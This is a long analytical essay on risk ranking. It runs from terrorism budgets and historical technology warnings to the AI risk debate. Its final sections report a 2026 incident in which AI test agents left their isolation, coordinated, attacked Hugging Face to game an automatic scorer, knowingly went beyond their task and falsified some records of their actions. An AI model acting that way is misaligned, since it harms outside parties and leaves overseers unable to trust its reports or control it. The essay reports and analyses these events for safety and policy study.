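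If a terrorist nuclear explosion would cost $5 trillion, lowering its yearly chance by 1.5 percentage points would justify the whole budget. But experts in the 2008 Oxford survey put the chance that nuclear terrorism would kill a million people anywhere before 2100 at only 15%, or less than 0.2% a year. By their estimate, even eliminating that danger would be worth only about $9 billion a year. The spending could still have been worthwhile if it prevented many attacks of several kinds, or if public fear was itself a serious harm, though that requires several generous assumptions at once.

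Measures against the same threat can be compared without knowing exactly how likely that threat is. Stewart and Mueller estimated in 2008 that strengthening cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, while putting armed air marshals on flights cost $180 million. If hijackings were more likely than they assumed, both figures would fall by the same proportion, so the doors would remain about 225 times as cost-effective. The comparison still depends on their judgement of how well each measure works, but officials can test some such judgements directly. In 2015 undercover investigators smuggled mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screening may still have deterred people who didn't know how often it failed.

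Some biodefence spending also protected people against other dangers. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from under $1 billion in 2001 to about $5 billion in 2012, although the anthrax letters had killed few people. The money helped pay for a safer smallpox vaccine, which doctors used in 2022 against mpox, a related disease. Evaluating the spending only against bioterrorist attacks would leave out that benefit.

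A rapid increase in security spending was reasonable in late 2001 because Al-Qaeda had just killed thousands of people in a morning and nobody knew whether it had more attacks ready. The case for keeping the budget so high weakened each year as investigators learned that most of the plots they uncovered were small and many were amateurish. Officials could have kept the reinforced cockpit doors and cut the least effective measures first, beginning with the air marshals.

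## What case histories show about early warnings of new technologies

Influenza, SARS and terrorism had all killed people before governments ranked them, so officials had some record to learn from, even if they misread it. Officials have no such record for a new technology. Some people believe that society usually ignores early warnings about a new technology until it has done serious harm, while others believe that most such warnings are exaggerated. Testing these claims properly would require a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, but the two best-known collections started from the outcomes.

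### Missed warnings and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes, mostly about hazards that authorities were slow to control. The first, from 2001, has 14 case studies, including asbestos, benzene and mad cow disease, and the second has 20, including leaded petrol and mercury poisoning. In the asbestos case, a British factory inspector reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers, but Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999.

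These cases show that a warning can be neglected for a century, but not how often that happens. The editors mostly chose hazards that had turned out badly, so a warning that came to nothing was unlikely to be included. Many of the warnings also concerned present threats. Asbestos was already making workers ill in 1898, so people who ignored the warnings about it were ignoring evidence rather than speculation.

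In the case of the ozone layer, by contrast, governments acted fairly quickly on a warning that was still speculative. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted from theory and laboratory data that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned the gases from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer.

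For the 2001 volume, the editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then searched for such cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They found 88 that somebody had called over-regulation, most of them in a handful of publications. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the danger did not exist. The table counts the verdicts listed in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 volume.

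| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner's count is too weak to support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Of the 88 cases that critics called false alarms, four met a strict definition, but that share is little evidence of how often regulators are wrong. The 32 uncertain cases may include many false alarms that can't be proven false, because showing that something is harmless takes a lot of data. If half of them were false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 20. The definition also excludes false warnings that regulators rightly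 ignored, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism. That claim led some British parents to refuse the vaccine, so it should count in any assessment of how reliable warnings are.

*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) objected that the "real risk" category was too broad. It included dangers that nobody had demonstrated, partly because Hansen's team had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. A real danger can also receive too much money. Abandoned waste sites are on the list as a real risk, but the Environmental Protection Agency's own staff had ranked them below problems on which the agency spent far less.

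Only one of the four genuine false alarms was about a new technology, the use of radiation to kill germs in food. The others were about saccharin, a 1976 influenza outbreak and a maize disease. Judging warnings about new technologies requires looking at individual cases and asking what people knew at the time.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that can cause tumours in hamsters into a common gut bacterium. He dropped the idea after another scientist objected. By 1973 new methods, known as recombinant DNA techniques, had made it easy to combine DNA from almost any two organisms. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to pause some of these experiments, and everyone did. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to resume.

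Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA had very little evidence about its risks. Berg and Singer (1995), two of the organisers, recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that even specialists did not know whether cells containing foreign genes posed any risk. The meeting recommended stricter containment for riskier experiments and advised against doing a few of them. The US National Institutes of Health made these recommendations conditions of its grants. Over the next twenty years, scientists carried out millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and the rules became much looser. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the original fears "greatly overstated".

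The precautions were still reasonable on the evidence available in 1975. The pause lasted about seven months, and officials could relax the rules as they learned more. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that the rules also improved safety in laboratories where many newcomers had never learned to handle microbes. But Francis Black of Yale had warned at an earlier meeting that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

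It is harder to say whether the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but would delay the harm from one that ends civilisation by only about a month. The weakened bacteria that scientists developed for these experiments also turned out to be hardier than expected.

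The participants at Asilomar were thinking about experiments they wanted to do immediately, though the conference is sometimes cited as a model for dealing with distant threats. Grace found little sign that anyone there prepared for dangers more than fifteen years away.

The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda on the grounds that a 1972 treaty already covered them, but the Soviet Union signed that treaty and broke it. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the Soviet Union sent three scientists to the meeting while proposing secret weapons work with the new technique. *Nuclear blindness*, a history of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, estimates that Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories, cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years. Its tasks included improving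 weapons through genetic engineering. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not at Asilomar. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) thinks he would have improved the discussion.

A meeting of scientists would probably not have stopped a government that was willing to break a treaty. It is also unclear whether engineered weapons were the greater danger. David Baltimore, another of the organisers, told Grace that natural organisms still make better weapons, and that worry about engineered ones had probably drawn attention away from natural ones. So scientists gave accidents about the right amount of attention for what they knew, but gave deliberate misuse too little.

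### Nanotechnology

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described microscopic machines that could build copies of themselves from ordinary matter. If they got out of control, they might consume every living thing, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, popularized the idea in a magazine article in 2000, and Michael Crichton published a thriller on a similar theme in 2002. Nobody had built such a machine or knew how to.

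Meanwhile, companies were already selling sunscreens and fabrics that contained nanoparticles, which are less than about 100 millionths of a millimetre across. Toxicologists had more ordinary reasons to worry about these, because very fine particles in polluted air damage the heart and lungs, and thin, durable fibres such as asbestos cause cancer. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the field for the British government. They judged self-replicating machines too remote to need regulation, and advised factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous until research showed otherwise. Drexler agreed that year that manufacturers would not need self-replicating machines.

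Research on the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology came slowly. In 2006 the US government spent about $38 million on it, roughly 3% of its nanotechnology budget. In 2008 a team led from Edinburgh injected long carbon nanotubes into mice and saw the same kind of inflammation that asbestos produces. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic in 2014. Doctors have not found widespread illness among people who work with nanotubes, but asbestos cancers take decades to appear.

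Public attention therefore went to the wrong threat at first, although specialists corrected this within a few years. The publicity about grey goo may even have helped, because it gave politicians a reason to ask for a review. But the word "nano" continued to cause confusion. In 2006, around 100 Germans had breathing trouble after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, which turned out to contain no nanoparticles. In 2008, participants in the Oxford survey ranked nanotechnology weapons and AI as the joint most likely causes of human extinction.

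### Genetically modified crops

Farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. Critics feared that the crops would poison people, cause allergies or harm wildlife. Regulators had laboratory tests and comparisons with ordinary crops, but no evidence from whole populations eating the food for years. European governments approved no new varieties for planting between 1998 and 2004.

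In 1999 researchers at Cornell University reported that pollen from insect-resistant maize killed monarch butterfly caterpillars in the laboratory. Two years later, larger field studies found that caterpillars seldom ate enough of the pollen to be harmed. Meanwhile, many farmers were growing crops that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate, and spraying the fields with it killed the milkweed that the caterpillars eat. Scientists disagree about how much of the monarch's decline this explains.

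In 2013, Hansen and Tickner still listed genetically modified organisms among their uncertain cases. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 publications and found no good evidence that food from genetically modified crops was less safe than other food. They also found that weeds had become resistant to glyphosate because so many farmers relied on it, and called this a major agricultural problem.

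Early testing of genetically engineered crops was sensible, but concern about eating them lasted longer than the evidence justified, and herbicide-resistant weeds received too little attention. Berg and Singer complained as early as 1995 that regulators demanded more of these crops than of conventionally bred ones, which are more likely to contain unknown genetic changes.

Caution about genetically modified crops meant forgoing some of their benefits. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies and found that the crops had raised yields by 22% on average and cut pesticide use by 37%. In the same year Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that delays to Golden Rice, which contains a source of vitamin A, had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India since 2002. Regulation and protest caused some of the delay, but early versions also contained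 little of the nutrient, and breeders struggled to match the yields of local varieties.

### Particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start a machine for smashing gold nuclei together. Newspapers asked whether it might destroy the Earth by making a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything around it into the same matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

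One team of physicists used astronomical evidence to put the chance of a catastrophe during ten years of experiments below 1 in 50 million, and described this limit as safe. With six billion people alive, the limit allows up to 120 expected deaths. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) doubted that anybody would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 bystanders.

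Using its most cautious assumptions, a second team put the chance at up to 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. An earlier draft gave the figure as 1 in 10,000, which the team said left "a comfortable margin of error". The team withdrew that phrase after Kent objected, but he understood that the US government had already relied partly on the original version when it approved the experiments.

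These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may be zero. Both teams also had theoretical reasons for thinking a catastrophe impossible. Kent did not dispute those reasons, but he objected to the claim that the astronomical evidence was enough without them. If the risk had been as high as the second team's limits allowed, the Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving until now.

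He then asked how small a risk of destroying the world would have to be to count as acceptable. British rules on radioactive waste required operators to keep reducing a risk until it fell below one in a million a year, for accidents that might kill about five people. If the acceptable chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing six billion people is

10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

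That is one in a million billion. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years would lower the limit to about 10⁻²².

Kent considered the objection that his limit ignores the benefits of research, since the chance that an experiment leads to a discovery that saves many lives could easily be greater than 10⁻¹⁵. Others proposed an "asteroid test", which would allow any experiment less likely to end humanity than an asteroid strike, a risk of about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that living with one danger is no reason to accept another that people could easily avoid.

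A more practical difficulty is that no single report could show that a risk is so small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. The full chance of a catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. One in a thousand is probably too low for the chance of a serious flaw, since one analysis suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals.

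With that chance of a flaw, an experiment could meet Kent's limit only if the yearly risk would be below 10⁻¹² even if the argument were wrong. Several independent arguments would help, because all of them would have to fail. But if every new activity required such certainty, almost none would be allowed.

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, shows that arguments for a new technology's safety can fail. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) reports that physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate at once, through a process nobody had observed. A year later a leading expert on that process questioned whether it happens. CERN then commissioned a new analysis based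 partly on the survival of certain stars. In the LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), physicists still expected black holes to evaporate, but also argued that stable ones would be harmless, because cosmic rays would have made them too and those stars had survived.

All five members of that group worked in CERN's theory division. Johnson argues that courts should be wary of such reviews, because almost everyone qualified to judge such an experiment hopes it will go ahead. A physicist who had worked on one of CERN's safety reports later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion", since the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter.

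The machines have run for years without harm, but they would almost certainly have done so even if the risk had been 1 in 50 million. A few careful papers were a reasonable effort for such an improbable danger. But the papers came too late, when the machines were built or nearly built, and were written by people with a stake in the answer. Kent wanted laboratories to agree on an acceptable risk well in advance and to involve experts who had no such stake.

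### The year 2000 problem

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so in January 2000 many computers would read "00" as 1900. A few specialists warned about this in the 1970s, but most organisations did nothing until the mid-1990s. Estimates of what they then spent worldwide start at around $300 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States.

Engineers had good evidence of the year 2000 computer problem before it occurred, because they could test programs by setting a computer's clock forward. Many programs failed these tests. When the date arrived, there were few serious failures. In one of the worst, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

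Defenders of the spending on year-2000 software repairs say that the repairs worked, much as defenders of homeland security say that their programmes prevented attacks. The claim about the repairs can at least be checked against Italy, Russia and many small American businesses, which prepared much less and also had few problems. The comparison is imperfect, because they relied less on old, custom software and could install corrected versions that others had paid for. But it suggests that much of the late spending on minor systems was unnecessary. The economist John Quiggin argued that organisations could have waited for such systems to fail and then fixed them. Banks, power companies and air traffic controllers could not sensibly have waited, but they would have paid less if they had stopped writing two-digit years into new software a decade earlier.

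### Dramatic threats and ordinary ones

| Technology | What people feared most | Could anyone test it first? | How attention compared with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Accidental release of a new germ | Partly | About right for accidents, too little for weapons |
| Nanotechnology | Self-replicating machines | No | On the wrong threat, then about right |
| Modified crops | Harm from eating them | Yes | Reasonable at first, then too much for too long |
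| Colliders | Destruction of the Earth | Only through astronomy | About the right amount, but too late |
| Year 2000 | Failure of essential computers | Yes | Too late, then too broad |

The five famous cases show that people can exaggerate one danger of a new technology while overlooking another. Fear of "grey goo" (runaway self-replicating nanomachines) drew attention away from the risks of nanoparticles, and fear of eating genetically modified crops drew attention away from herbicide-resistant weeds. Both neglected dangers resembled problems specialists already understood, so specialists could have studied them early and cheaply. The cases can't show how often warnings are right, because they are famous partly for being dramatic.

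Testing mattered at least as much as the original level of concern. Biologists could relax their rules because they learned something from each year of experiments, whereas physicists learned almost nothing about strangelets from a year without incident.

### Manufactured doubt and entrenched technologies

Some warnings fail because somebody profits from uncertainty. Studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In 1954 American tobacco companies ran newspaper advertisements saying that experts disagreed, and for decades they paid for research and publicity that kept the question open. An executive at one company wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." Oil companies later did something similar. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found in 2023 that between 63% and 83% of the warming projections made by Exxon's own scientists from 1977 to 2003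 had proved accurate. For much of that time, the company publicly stressed the uncertainty of climate science.

Hansen and Tickner suspect that similar campaigns explain why so many real dangers appear on lists of false alarms. That is plausible for some of these dangers, but doubt can be justified even when an industry benefits from it. Opponents of a technology can also use uncertainty, by demanding proof that a food will never harm anyone. In the tobacco and oil cases, the best evidence of bad faith is that the companies' own staff accepted what the companies disputed in public.

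Delaying action on a new technology makes it harder to change. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from car exhausts would slowly poison the public. A US government committee found no grounds for a ban and asked for more research, most of which the industry then paid for. By the time independent scientists had good evidence of widespread harm, refineries and engines worldwide depended on leaded petrol. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

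In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what needs changing. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. This gives planners a reason to act on weak evidence, but mainly in ways that keep their options open, such as monitoring, small trials and rules with an expiry date. Berg and Singer thought the most useful feature of the recombinant DNA rules was that officials could revise them, and noted that strict rules often survive after a danger proves minimal.

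### What false alarms cost

The harm from delaying a useful technology is harder to count than the harm from ignoring a warning, because the people who would have benefited rarely know it. US regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after studies in which animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. They approved few new uses until the 1980s. In 1981, the World Health Organization concluded that food irradiated at ordinary doses was safe. Hansen and Tickner cite a US Department of Agriculture estimate that the benefits of irradiation would be 2.2 to 2.8 times its costs, but they doubt that the public lost much, because better hygiene can also prevent food poisoning and many shoppers didn't want irradiated food.

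Nuclear power may be a more serious example. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed reactors early, and coal plants replaced much of their electricity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the resulting air pollution killed about 1,100 more people a year. The effect of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island on the American industry is less clear. According to Hansen and Tickner, electricity companies had already deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, mostly for financial reasons, though critics blame the accident for ending the construction of new plants.

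Hansen and Tickner also argue that false alarms can encourage innovation that makes up for the harm they cause. For instance, worries about saccharin led companies to develop other sweeteners, and the influenza scare of 1976 left the United States with a national system for detecting disease. These are real benefits, but a government can fund better disease surveillance without a false alarm.

The 1976 swine flu scare began when twelve soldiers in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of a rare nerve disease from less than one in a million to between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000. The epidemic never came. Compensation and legal costs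 probably added another $100 million to the programme's cost.

The 1976 decision to vaccinate Americans against swine flu looks better on the evidence available early that year. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an outbreak. Officials feared that they could not then distribute it in time, since in 1957 Americans had received only about a quarter of the doses before the main wave struck. Later in 1976, no new outbreak had appeared, and tests on volunteers and monkeys suggested that the virus was mild. The case for storing the vaccine was now stronger than it had been in March, but the programme went ahead.

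## How the ranking of AI risks changed as evidence arrived

In 1976 the evidence about swine flu changed within months, while the vaccination programme went ahead as planned. The evidence about AI has changed over several years, and people were ranking its dangers throughout. In early 2023 the fear that AI systems might escape their makers' control rested almost entirely on argument. By late 2026 a limited loss of control had happened at one of the leading AI companies.

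### Urgent or only important

In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May many leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Critics objected mainly to the ranking. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that the risks of AI were "real and here now" and that people should focus on those instead of science fiction. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that Covid-19, the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine and climate change were all urgent already. It added that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors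 might kill everyone, they should have been shutting down their data centres.

The urgency of a threat depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the harm arrives. A threat ten years away that needs nine years of research is urgent now. In 2023 nobody knew how long it would take to make very powerful AI safe, so neither side of the debate could show whether the work could wait.

*Nature*'s editorial that June also suggested that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) replied within weeks, and Price later expanded the reply. He pointed out that some of the field's leading scientists were giving the warnings, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the warnings as confidently as such a large danger would require.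 Companies may profit from a warning, which is a reason to check it but doesn't make it false.

Price proposed the safety record of airlines, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. The comparison is weaker than it looks because airlines make so many flights that this rate still produces about three serious accidents a year, and they learn from each one. For an accident that could happen only once, the limit has to apply to the total risk from the whole enterprise.

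Price accepted that time and money are finite, but thought this was a reason for the two camps to work together. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, similarly argued that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. This is true where the remedies overlap, as with a law that lets outsiders inspect AI systems, which could expose both biased decisions and dangerous abilities. But auditing hiring software will do little to stop someone building a biological weapon, so some competition for money and staff remains. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines did not test that competition.

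More data on present harms would probably not have settled the argument. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments made by guests on a popular technology podcast. When optimistic conclusions were paired with pessimistic ones, 82% of the pairs on existential risk were contradictory, compared with 37% on jobs. Yet the two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both considered extinction unacceptable and agreed about what AI could do at the time. They disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are an odd sample, but the forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 also differed mainly in their predictions. The most useful evidence would therefore show how failures begin and whether anyone can contain them.

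### How much proof to ask for

By 2024 the dispute had moved to legislation. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged him to veto it because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

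Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A tester can quickly find out whether a model will insult an ethnic group, but not whether it subtly associates that group with worse jobs. Disasters without precedent also leave no evidence until they happen.

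A strict standard of proof can lead people to overlook present harms too. Researchers who mostly come from a few countries may never look for caste discrimination, for instance. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, who said there had been no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI, a harm that critics of the extinction warnings regarded as well established.

Casper and colleagues conclude that regulators should begin with rules that produce evidence, and set out 15 goals for such rules. They think it makes little sense to reject a transparency requirement for lack of evidence when its purpose is to supply it. They also compare calls for more proof with the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies, and note that five of the 17 signatories of one article making such a call had company ties that the article did not list.

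The comparison with tobacco is open to the same objection as other collections of ignored warnings, because it draws on controversies in which the doubters turned out to be wrong. The 17 signatories asked for a high standard of proof only before "highly committal" policies, which need not include disclosure rules. Many supporters of evidence-based policy now want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect independent researchers. The remaining disagreement is narrower and concerns whether to adopt expensive restrictions before the evidence arrives.

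The International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, while waiting may leave them too late to prevent harm. The 2025 edition treated scams, fake sexual images and biased decisions as established harms, and found partial evidence for hacking by AI, biological attacks and loss of control.

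Waiting makes sense only if better evidence will arrive before the harm and leave enough time to use it. Agreeing in advance on which findings would trigger which measures can make it easier to choose between acting early and waiting. People who disagree about whether a warning sign will appear can still agree on what to do if it does, although the plan fails if nobody notices the sign.

### Objections to the numbers

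Other critics rejected the probabilities themselves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of existential risk from AI present speculation as measurement. They wrote that governments have to set priorities and, for example, do not worry much about an alien invasion. In a book published in 2024, they wrote, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." RAND's analysts gave no figure for AI in their assessment that year for a similar reason.

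*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that written probabilities show who consistently predicts AI progress well. This is useful for questions that are answered soon but less so for extinction, because in the largest tournament on the subject, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to participants' views of the long-term danger.

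A stronger reply is that a minister who spends nothing on a threat is already treating its probability, or the benefit of acting, as very low. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the existential risk were negligible, such as better cyber security. These are sensible first steps, but choosing policies this way excludes any measure that would help only if the danger were real, however large it might be.

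AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the effects of automated decisions, objects to ranking risks by multiplying their probability by the number of lives at stake. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by countless future lives, will outweigh any present concern, including human rights. They say the calculation favours harms that are easy to count and draws money towards imagined disasters, even though it looks neutral. They still take long-term risks seriously, and in one of their examples, human rights violations lead to the erosion of democracy and then to a society that can no longer cooperate against existential threats.

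Their objection works against arguments that depend on trillions of unborn people. But a 1% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, so a planner can leave out future generations and still rank the threat high. The ranking then depends on whether 1% is a reasonable estimate. It is similarly hard to estimate how likely the erosion of democracy is to end in global catastrophe, because nobody has a record of how often it does.

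### Whether AI would seek power

If nobody can measure the probability, the quality of the argument for the threat matters more. A leading argument holds that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable AI system will probably seek it, at humanity's expense. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides this into three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help an AI system achieve a wide range of goals.
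2. Many AI systems would therefore pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the third would make power-seeking an existential threat, but Thorstad argues that the usual defences establish much less. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might similarly value power without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it.

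Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. In the best-known model, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, shutting down leads to a single final state, while staying on leaves many states within reach. Most ways of rearranging the values that a system places on these states favour staying on. Thorstad replies that training does not arrange values at random. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady crossing the road, even though there are many ways to harm her and only a few ways to help her.

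Thorstad is right that the third claim needs its own support. His criticism shows that the argument is incomplete, but not that the danger is small. He wants the case for existential risk to be as strong as the political interest in it, whereas Price puts the burden of proof on anyone who would set the risk aside. A planner need not accept either rule, and can fund work on the threat in proportion to how plausible the third claim seems. Thorstad concludes that doubts about speculative threats make work on poverty, health and climate change relatively more attractive.

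Part of his case rests on how language models behave. He asked one whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right moral reasons. That is some evidence that modern systems understand what people want, but it doesn't show that they will act on it during a long, difficult task, which is where the evidence from 2026 is most relevant.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

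METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that AI agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The next month OpenAI was testing how well its agents, which were meant to work in isolation, could exploit software flaws. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. A design mistake had made some of the test tasks impossible, and many of the agents assigned to these looked for a way to cheat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked, even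 though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

Some agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained false entries, all of them small. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents were targeting the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

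Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal prototype that the company did not plan to release. Testing models only before public release would therefore have come too late.

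METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on one week of activity, and relied heavily on AI tools they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though METR says nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without a note in the text. The investigators examined neither how well OpenAI's safeguards worked nor a related intrusion into the company's own systems.

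The break-in was the largest of several such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described similar escapes by its agents, and that METR had documented dozens of other incidents at all the major AI companies.

### Which fears the incident bears on

The incident gives planners evidence about some of the feared scenarios and almost none about others.

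| Feared scenario | What the incident shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents attack computer systems without orders | They did, in large numbers | How much damage they could do to hospitals or power grids |
| Agents work together against their instructions | Hundreds did, for days | Whether they would do so for any aim beyond a test score |
| Developers fail to notice | OpenAI missed the attack as it happened | How often this happens elsewhere |
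| AI systems seek lasting power over people | Very little | Whether longer tasks or more capable systems would lead to it |
| Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon | Nothing | The whole question |

The agents pursued access and information that would help them reach a goal, which in Thorstad's terms supports a modest form of the second claim. Their behaviour fell far short of what the third claim describes. But the incident weakens the reassurance he drew from a chatbot's sensible answers, because these agents recognised a limit and crossed it anyway.

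The July incident also exposes a weakness in rankings that sort AI risks into only two groups. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) put job losses, bias and the concentration of power in an "observable" group that demands immediate action. He put misaligned superintelligence and self-improving AI in a "speculative" group that he thought diverted attention from the first. He counted ordinary alignment failures as observable, but believed that standard techniques were reducing catastrophic ones by orders of magnitude each year. The July incident falls between his two groups because it involved existing systems and did real harm to another company, yet matters mostly as a sign that something worse could happen. His observable group also includes a forecast, since its figure of more than 300 million jobs "at risk" doesn't count jobs already lost.

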